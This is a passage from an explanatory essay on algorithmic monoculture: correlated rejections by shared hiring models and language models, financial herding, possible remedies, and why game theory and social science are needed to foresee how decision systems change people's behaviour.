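The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are small, about 4 per cent with two firms and 0.2 per cent with three. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that firms choosing freely among any number of shared and private rankings get at least half of the best total value they could have achieved. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that every ranking is more likely to order two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If rankings can be biased enough to break the second assumption,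 the loss has no such limit.

### How often every system fails the same person

An applicant whom every employer rejects can lose far more than the employers do. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures how common this is by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio above 1 means that the failures fall on the same people more often than they would by chance.

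*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three commercial systems for each of three tasks: recognising facial emotions, spoken commands and the sentiment of a text. On one set of faces, the three systems were wrong 28, 34 and 39 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would have failed on 3.8 per cent of the faces, but they failed on 15.2 per cent, four times as many. Shared failures exceeded the rate expected from independent errors in all eleven datasets. To reproduce this with independent errors, the researchers had to assume that about a quarter of the cases were some 3.5 times as hard as the average, as in the example of applicants with unusual careers.

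Better models did little for cases that competing systems also got wrong. When one system improved from one year to the next, cases that both its rivals got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors it could have corrected, but only 10 per cent of those it did correct.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied job applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company pymetrics had screened the applicants by how they played online games. Its models turned down 42 per cent of applications on average, which usually meant that no human considered them. If decisions at that rate were independent, about 3 per cent of people who applied for four positions would be rejected from all four. The actual figure was 10 per cent. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected from all ten.

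Researchers had pymetrics run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, and each applicant passed at least 52. But to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, people would have had to apply for 25 positions of the kind that similar applicants sought, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The researchers also reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and found that the rate of total rejection was what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had made the fictitious applicants about equally attractive, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. This weakens the comparison with real applicants, who differ in ability. The pymetrics data contain no separate measure of ability, so some of the 4 per cent may have been rejected everywhere because they were less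 able.

### Language models with the same blind spots

Different language models tend to make similar mistakes, so an employer that switches models may not get a different opinion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies.

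Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 résumés and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When language models ranked the applicants, about 20 per cent got none, even with all 20 models in use.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, traced much of this agreement to post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give better answers. They asked ten models from different developers to choose between pairs of short career profiles, and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models picked her less than half the time. Chance alone would exclude about 1 per cent of candidates. The models excluded 5.6 per cent before post-training and 17.3 per cent after.

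Most of the increase probably came from the models getting better at judging skills and experience, which is what employers want. But post-training also made them 3.6 percentage points less likely to pick older candidates. Afterwards, they excluded 20.1 per cent of older candidates and 14.5 per cent of younger ones. These rates don't carry over directly to real hiring, because choosing between two profiles always means rejecting one, and the profiles contained much less than a full résumé.

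### What a shared model replaces

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that such figures count rejections, not people without jobs. (Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 result.) With a fixed number of jobs, sharing a model changes who goes without one but not how many people do. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one either way, because an employer whose first choice has taken another job hires the next person on its list. In the ten-employer example, independent employers can accept nearly every qualified applicant only if there are enough jobs.

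Kim and colleagues' simulations also show some benefits for applicants when each firm has one job to fill. With a single shared model, the people who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the same few applicants received most of the offers and could choose among them. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job under the shared model, whereas it multiplied that chance by seven when firms chose at random. A shared model therefore gives less of an advantage to people who have time to send many applications.

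The objection has less force where the number of places isn't fixed. A speech recogniser that fails one customer doesn't serve another instead. Hedden and Raghavan treat lending like hiring because lenders have a limited amount to lend, but a bank that refuses a sound borrower may lend less rather than lend the money to someone else.

Human judgements were never fully independent either. Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents, so ten managers may share a prejudice just as ten copies of a model do. When Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two models on 656 images of skin lesions, the doctors' results overlapped more than the models'. However, the models' results overlapped most on dark skin, while the doctors' showed no such pattern.

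Applicants can also adapt to one standard with less effort than to many. If each employer's test takes 20 hours of preparation, preparing for ten separate tests takes 200 hours, while preparing for one shared test takes 20. This reduced effort also makes gaming the standard more worthwhile, for example by writing a résumé with the language model that every employer uses for screening. Adapting doesn't help an applicant who gets a lower score from the model because of her age.

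Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the damage. If every employer's model rejects the same good applicants, a firm with a different test can hire them with few rivals. But it first has to discover that they are good, and it has no record of how the people it rejected would have performed.

Even firms that look for different things may make similar choices if their software measures everyone in the same way. pymetrics trained its models on each client's own employees, but the rejections still overlapped, perhaps because the models relied largely on the same games. Applicants could play these games only once every 330 days. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments in which language models kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by differing, whereas people's choices became more varied.

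### Rejected everywhere for one reason

Suppose every hospital rejects a surgeon because he failed his licensing exam. A single reason shuts him out of his profession, but it is a good one, and few people would want some hospitals to lower their standards for him. Hedden and Raghavan recount a different case from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Employer after employer rejected Kyle Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

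The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that systemic exclusion can be wrong even when it isn't discriminatory. She thinks that when a shared screen keeps people from any human consideration, they could reasonably object if an easily adopted alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than shift it to someone else. Hedden and Raghavan reply that human consideration is usually worth little to an applicant who still doesn't get the job.

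The reason for a rejection can also be arbitrary without being clearly mistaken. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individuals. Suppose model A rejects a job applicant whom model B would accept, and nothing favours A over B. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something that can't be divided should have equal chances of getting it. If the applicant's claim is as good as those of the people A accepts, an industry that uses only A denies her any chance without good reason. Hedden and Raghavan answer that most applicants don't have equal claims, since some are better qualified, and that fairness may only require giving the job to the best of them.

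Being rejected everywhere for the same reason doesn't seem to be a wrong in itself, as the surgeon's case suggests. But if the reason is mistaken or arbitrary, repetition makes the harm worse and the error harder to discover. Ten rejections from the same model look like ten separate opinions to the applicant and to the next employer who notices the gap in her career.

### Common models in finance

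Banks and funds that share a model may all act at the same moment. Suppose ten funds hold the same bond, and each sells £100 million of it on one day in 100. If they decide independently, two or more sell together on about one day in 230. If they share a model, all ten sell on one day in 100, putting £1 billion of bonds on the market at once. The price then falls, which may prompt others to sell and set off a chain of responses.

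The Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks for the G20, warned in October 2025 that using the same models and specialised hardware too widely could lead to herding (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to Funcas' *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), the three largest providers supply 44 per cent of the third-party AI models used by British financial firms, up from 18 per cent in 2022. This figure measures dependence on suppliers and doesn't show that the firms trade alike. The IMF's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) advises authorities to plan for simultaneous failures and avoid policies that favour a small set of approved providers.

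The type of algorithm may matter as much as the number of suppliers. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated Q-learning investors coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

### Lotteries and different suppliers

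Creel's preferred remedy is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening. Suppose the ten employers keep their shared model, but each reads a random tenth of the applications the model rejects. A qualified applicant whom the model rejects has a 65 per cent chance that at least one employer reads her application. The share of qualified applicants whom nobody considers falls from 20 per cent to 7 per cent.

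For a typical pymetrics position, with about 2,400 applications, this would mean reading about 100 applications beyond the 1,400 the model recommended. Each employer has to run its own lottery, because a single lottery run by the vendor would pick the same people for every employer.

Buying models from different suppliers may help less. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, firms that used recent models from five companies excluded only slightly more applicants than firms that picked models at random. The recent models also chose better applicants, so a firm that picked an older model for variety would lose some accuracy. In pricing experiments, too, sellers using different models could still keep prices high.

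Employers could instead pool their judgements. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, firms that all used the average of everyone's estimates hired the best people, followed by firms that each used their own estimate, and then by firms that all used the same single estimate. If ten independent estimates each have a typical error of 0.5, their average has an error of about 0.16. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.65, roughly what Kim and colleagues found for résumé ratings by different companies' models, the average still has an error of 0.41. Pooling also gives every firm the same ranking, so they all underrate the same candidates.

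An employer can't tell from its own records whether other employers are rejecting the same people. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard audits that compare biases across firms, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest using regulators' powers to obtain data from vendors. pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and the researchers worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing theirs.

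## Why game theory and social science are needed, and how far they help

Even complete data from every vendor wouldn't show how applicants would respond to a rule that nobody has used yet. This is the usual reason for saying that computer scientists need game theory and the social sciences to foresee what a decision system will do. The argument has four premises:

1. Deploying a decision system changes people's behaviour, and so changes the data.
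2. Data gathered before deployment can't by themselves show what the change will be.
3. Models of incentives, together with studies of people's beliefs, costs and institutions, supply part of the missing knowledge.
4. That knowledge is worth what it costs.

Premise 2 has a short proof. The other three are true of some systems and false of others.

### Where deployment changes little

Fybish and Susnjak propose a matrix for sorting systems by how much premise 1 matters. They rate each system low, medium or high on two scales. Strength is how far deployment changes the data, and impact is how serious the consequences of that change are. Their examples are:

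| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low strength | Earthquake aftershock forecasts | Forecasts of demand for shop stock | A trading model that exploits a market once |
| Medium strength | Personal music recommendations | Online shop recommendations | Bail risk scores |
| High strength | Characters in a computer game | Surge pricing | Credit scores |

Impact here includes only the effects that arise because a prediction changes the data it is meant to predict. A hurricane forecast can save many lives, but its impact in this sense is negligible because it doesn't change the hurricane's path.

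Premise 1 is close to false for aftershocks and shop stock, where Fybish and Susnjak recommend ordinary monitoring for outside changes. They think automatic retraining is safe where strength is medium or high but impact is low. Where impact is high, they want people to redesign the model instead of retraining it automatically.

They accept that placing a system in the matrix is subjective, and some of their own placements are doubtful. They rate stock forecasts as medium impact because bad forecasts lead to spoilage and lost sales, but these losses come from forecast errors rather than from forecasts changing demand. They also assign no zone to surge pricing or online shop recommendations in their written advice. Given these problems, the matrix is more useful as a list of questions than as a measurement.

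The same kind of model can also belong in different cells depending on who uses it. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen argues that a prediction's effect depends on how many people it reaches, whether they believe it, and whether it matters to them. His own forecast that a bank will collapse tomorrow would have no effect, but the same forecast from an influential think tank might start a run. Wisconsin's dropout warnings reached the schools and concerned something important, yet the schools seem to have done little differently. The rest of the argument does not apply to a system if nobody acts on its output.

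### Two towns with the same records

Suppose a lender runs a pilot in two towns. It lends £1,000 to everyone who applies, asks for £1,100 back, and records whether each applicant had £500 in savings. In both towns, 40 per cent of applicants had the savings, and 95 per cent of them repaid, compared with 80 per cent of those without. Overall, 86 per cent repaid and the lender lost an average of £54 a loan. It now plans to lend only to people with savings, and expects to gain an average of £45 a loan.

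In Northtown, anyone without savings can borrow £500 from a relative for the day of the application. In Southtown, relatives don't lend, but people can save £500 over a few months, and having the savings makes them more likely to repay. A loan is worth the trouble in both towns, so once the lender announces its rule, every applicant has £500. In Northtown 86 per cent repay, as before, and the lender still loses £54 a loan. In Southtown 95 per cent repay, and it gains £45 a loan.

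The pilot records are the same for both towns, so any method that uses only those records must make the same forecast for both. The true repayment rates are nine points apart, so this forecast is wrong by at least 4.5 points in at least one town. A million more pilot loans wouldn't help, because they would only give a more precise measure of what the towns have in common. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes the general difficulty of using historical data to predict outcomes under future models.

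The lender can't tell the towns apart without knowing whether relatives lend and whether savings help people repay, and its files contain neither fact.

Old records are more informative if an earlier rule treated similar people differently. Fybish and Susnjak describe a method that uses a model's own past predictions as an extra input. The method works only if an analyst can separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the features behind it. A lender that had once rewarded savings in randomly chosen branches could separate the two. But its records would come from an earlier deployment, so they don't contradict premise 2.

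### Learning by trying the rule

The lender could also launch the rule in both towns and wait. About 14 of the first 100 borrowers would default in Northtown and 5 in Southtown, so the lender would soon know which town was which without a theory of why. Retraining also relies on observing how people respond, as do online experiments, which randomly assign users to different versions of a system, and bandit algorithms, which gradually send more cases to whichever option has done best so far.

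Theory is not always necessary. A search engine that tests a new order of results gets clicks within seconds, and a bad order does little harm. But a lender has to wait a year to see who repays, and some responses take even longer. Margins at German petrol stations began to rise only about a year after both local rivals had adopted pricing software, so a six-month trial would have missed the increase.

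Mistakes made while learning can also be expensive. The lender in the first example breaks even when 9 per cent of borrowers default and loses £10 a loan when 10 per cent do. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, it would need to make about 13,500 loans under each rule, and it would lose about £135,000 on those made under the worse rule. In medicine or criminal justice, the mistakes would harm patients or defendants.

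Retraining has a further weakness when predictions help cause the outcomes they predict. King and Mertens point out that self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals". The hospital mortality model described earlier, for example, would leave doctors with no errors to learn from.

Randomised experiments avoid that problem, but they can give misleading results when treated and untreated people compete. Suppose 200 workers on a freelancing site apply for 100 jobs, and the site gives a random half of them a tool that improves their applications. The workers with the tool get 60 of the jobs and the others get 40. The tool therefore appears to raise a worker's chance of a job by 20 percentage points. But if the site gives the tool to everybody, there are still 100 jobs for 200 people, and the chance is 50 per cent, as it was before. If employers find the improved applications harder to tell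 apart and leave five jobs unfilled, the chance falls to 47.5 per cent, so the tool leaves workers worse off despite its apparent benefit in the trial.

Statisticians call this interference, where one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Something similar may have happened on Freelancer.com, where workers with access to an AI writing tool seemed to get more callbacks but the share of jobs that led to a hire did not noticeably change. The usual remedy is to assign whole markets, such as cities, to one version or the other. But a site with 200,000 workers may operate in only 20 cities, which makes the comparison much less precise. The comparison also still fails if employers hire across city boundaries.

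Experiments therefore reduce the need for theory most where outcomes appear quickly, errors do little harm and people don't compete. Elsewhere, a decision-maker needs some idea of what to expect before it starts experimenting, if only to choose which rules to try and how to divide people into groups.

### What each discipline adds

In mechanism design, a branch of game theory, researchers look for rules under which people do best by behaving as the designer wants, for example by telling the truth. Suppose a city has three flats, and three families who all like Park best, River second and Station least. One family values them at 10, 9 and 0. If the city fills the flats according to first choices and breaks ties by lot, this family has an equal chance of each flat when all three answer honestly, which is worth about 6.3 to it on average. If it says it likes River best while the others ask for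 Park, it is sure to get River, which is worth 9, and the city's data will contain a preference that the family doesn't have.

Under a rule called random serial dictatorship, the city draws the families' order by lot, and each family in turn takes its favourite remaining flat. Reporting honestly is still worth 6.3 to the family, but pretending to prefer River is worth only 6. No family can gain by misstating its preferences under this rule, so the data continue to reflect families' true preferences.

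*Mechanism Design for Social Good* (Abebe and Goldner, 2018) notes that random serial dictatorship fails some standards of fairness. Real housing lists are also harder to design for, because people can turn down one flat to wait for another, and it may be impossible to make honesty their best strategy. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) describes Spliddit, a website that already uses other designs to divide rent, chores and credit for group projects. When it divides credit, nobody's report affects their own share, so nobody gains by exaggerating. This guarantee requires at least four collaborators.

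Mechanism design requires knowing what people want and what they can do, which structural estimation tries to measure. The analyst writes down a model of people's choices, uses their behavior to estimate what they want and how much money or effort each action takes, and then predicts their response to a rule nobody has tried. The Kenya experiment did this by paying people to change their phone habits. The lender could offer randomly chosen people in both towns a small reward for showing £500 in savings, and check a month later whether the money was still there. The predictions for new rules are only as good as the model of choice, and in Kenya the model predicted much more gaming than occurred.

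Field experiments can test a single step in the argument without such a model. Abebe and Goldner mention studies that hid workers' past wages from employers on an online platform, or imposed a minimum wage there, to see who was hired. Platforms make these experiments easy to run, though the interference described above can affect them.

Ethnographers spend long periods with the people they study and may discover facts that nobody thought to record. The sociologist Matthew Desmond lived among poor tenants in Milwaukee before he and his colleagues compiled a national database of evictions. As Abebe and Goldner recount, he showed that eviction was far more common than earlier records suggested, and argued that it is a cause of poverty. If he is right, a tenant-screening model that counts past evictions against applicants may worsen the poverty it treats as a warning sign. In the lender's case,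 twenty conversations in Northtown might be enough to learn about the helpful relatives.

Institutional analysis examines who acts on a prediction, and under what rules and pressures. Suppose the makers of a bail tool guarantee that it treats two groups equally, and it recommends releasing 70 of every 100 defendants in each. If judges accept all of its release recommendations for one group but overrule a fifth of them for the other, they release 70 of every 100 defendants in the first group and 56 in the second. The court's decisions are then unequal even though the tool's recommendations are equal, as its makers guaranteed.

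### What formal models leave out

The bail example comes from an argument in Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to leave out everything else. Selbst and colleagues think that this habit leads research on fair machine learning into five "abstraction traps":

- In the framing trap, designers leave out part of the system that produces the result, such as the judge.
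- In the portability trap, they move a solution from one setting to another where it doesn't fit.
- In the formalism trap, they replace a social idea such as fairness with a formula that can't capture it.
- In the ripple effect trap, they overlook how new technology changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it.
- In the solutionism trap, they overlook the possibility that the best solution isn't technical.

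Game theory helps most with the ripple effect trap, because it models how people will respond. It gives much less protection against the formalism trap. An employer that fires someone because of her race breaks the law, but it may lawfully fire the same person for another reason. The outcome is the same in both cases, so a formula based only on outcomes can't distinguish them, even if it includes best responses. A model of incentives can also fall into the portability trap, because measuring how easily borrowers move card balances reveals little about how people fill in visa applications.

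Economists' standard assumptions can also fail. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people on online platforms departed from them, sometimes enough to change which design was best. Even if people are perfectly rational, there may be several equilibria, as in the earlier hiring example. Theory identified both, but only a study of what workers and employers expected could show which one a particular town was in.

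Robert Northcott (2022) argues in *Reflexivity and Fragility* that what matters for method is whether causal relations are fragile, holding only briefly or now and then, and not whether studying something changes it. If an app that lends £500 for a day reaches Southtown next spring, the lender's careful study of the town will be out of date. This objection counts against any social science that offers precise forecasts, but less against the advice to avoid features that are very easy to fake, which the robust rule followed in Kenya.

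Sometimes the social science needed doesn't exist yet. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2023) says that how people respond to learning their own scores is understudied, although regulators increasingly push for disclosure. Premise 3 still holds despite these objections because it claims to provide only part of what is missing. A lender can learn from game theory that the cost of a temporary £500 matters, but someone still has to find out what that cost is.

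### Language models as simulated subjects

Asking a language model to play the applicants would be much cheaper than going to Northtown, but the evidence so far on whether this works is mixed. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did. But a lender with a new rule lacks comparable data on how people respond to it.

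Simulations of particular people have done less well. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave language models extensive information about members of an American survey panel and had the models answer as those people would. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the correlation between the simulated and real answers averaged only about 0.2, and the simulated answers varied less than the real ones.

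Yuan Gao and colleagues tested language models' strategic thinking in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2025). In their game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and get what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets 20 more. The best request depends on how far ahead you think the other player has reasoned. Nearly all the models and methods they tried failed to reproduce the spread of human choices. The causes of failure were hard to predict and included the language of the prompt and the role the model was given. Language models also kept making similar choices in the experiments mentioned earlier.

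This lack of variety is a serious problem here because gaming does most of its damage when some people find it much easier than others. Simulated applicants who are too similar would therefore make a weak rule look safe. The models in the 2025 tests are now old, and newer ones may imitate people better. Even a better model would have no information about whether relatives in Northtown lend each other money, unless someone had written it down. But it could be used to list such possibilities, and a list of twenty ways to fake savings would be useful to take to the town. Simulated subjects are best for finding possibilities and testing the wording of a study, while establishing what happens requires real people.

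### When the knowledge is worth its cost

Premise 4 fails if the work costs more than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose a rule designed to resist gaming costs a lender £5 per applicant in lost accuracy, whether or not anybody games it. The ordinary rule costs nothing if applicants don't game it and £20 per applicant if they do. The lender should choose the resistant rule if it thinks the chance of gaming is above 25 per cent.

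If a lender puts the chance of gaming at 30 per cent, it chooses the resistant rule and pays £5 per applicant. If a study settled whether people would game, the lender would pay £5 only in the 30 per cent of cases where they do, or £1.50 on average. The study is therefore worth at most £3.50 per applicant, which is £35,000 for a lender with 10,000 applicants and £3,500 for one with 1,000, so a small lender can afford some interviews but not a field experiment.

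Designing for manipulation that never comes can do real damage. If a lender raises its cutoff to allow for faked points, it shuts out good borrowers who haven't faked any. The technical methods also have limits. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* says that most existing work relies on strict assumptions, which make its techniques hard to apply. Hiring a sociologist isn't enough by itself either. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, observes that ethicists and lawyers can't always state what they expect in a form engineers can use, and that engineers can't always explain a system's behaviour in terms ethicists and lawyers understand.

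However, the lender's calculation leaves out the costs to applicants, including good borrowers who buy points or who default because their loan was too expensive. A study's combined benefit to lenders and applicants can therefore exceed its cost even when no lender would pay for it, which is a reason for regulators or public funders to do so.

### Using the effect or cancelling it

A decision-maker who can foresee how a prediction will change people must still decide what to do about it. In *Managing Performative Models*, Donal Khosrowi (2023) contrasts two answers and finds neither fully convincing. On the appraisal view, a model's effect on the world can count in its favour, for example when a forecast steers the public towards safer behaviour. On the mitigation view, the modeller should include people's response in the model so that the published forecast comes true.

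A forecast that allows for people's response to it can be more accurate and still lead to a worse outcome. Suppose 12,000 people will fall ill in an epidemic if nobody publishes a forecast, and every two cases in a published forecast frighten people into preventing one. If the epidemiologists publish 12,000, only 6,000 people fall ill. The forecast is badly wrong, but van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, suggest that a model can also succeed by changing the course of an epidemic. If the epidemiologists allow for the response, they publish 8,000 and are accurate, but 8,000 people fall ill, 2,000 more than with the first forecast.

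Choosing accuracy therefore also means choosing an outcome, and Khosrowi uses this point to argue against the mitigation view. The same is true in machine learning. In *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, Tsov, Kirev and colleagues (2025) note that minimising performative risk keeps a model accurate but does not account for the effect on the population.

The appraisal view also risks encouraging exaggeration. If a forecast of 12,000 cases is good, a forecast of 20,000 is better, because then only 2,000 people fall ill. But after one or two such forecasts, people would stop believing them. Staying at home also has drawbacks, and reasonable people disagree about how much of it is worthwhile. Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard concluded in 2022 that changing behaviour is "never a legitimate purpose for a model", because scientists would be making a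 decision that belongs to the public.

Khosrowi suggests a principle he calls orthogonality, under which modellers should make the same choices whatever outcome they personally favour. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, replies that putting accuracy first is itself a value judgement, and that scientists who expect their forecast to change behaviour can't simply pretend it won't. His objection is sound, but orthogonality is still useful because it forbids forecasters from picking a number to produce the result they want.

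Ortmann thinks whether it is justified to steer people's behavior depends on openness and authority. Economists who design a government auction try to change how bidders behave, but nobody thinks they are deceiving anyone, because the government asked them to and everyone knows that people chose the rules. A doctor who warns a patient about diet has the patient's consent. Ortmann thinks covert steering can also be justified, but only under narrow conditions, such as when any choice of model would steer people one way or another.

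Van Basshuysen holds scientists responsible for their predictions, including harmful effects they could have foreseen, while universities, journals, the press and political institutions share responsibility for how much influence those predictions have. For predictive systems, *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) extends the responsibility to developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers.

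A private lender usually has neither a mandate, as an auction designer does, nor the consent of the people it affects, as a doctor does. It is entitled to decide how much risk to take with its own money. But when its forecasts push some borrowers into default and help others to save, it also decides who gains and who loses, without giving borrowers a say. A regulator could give borrowers a say by requiring the lender to state the intended effect of its lending rule and checking whether the rule has that effect.
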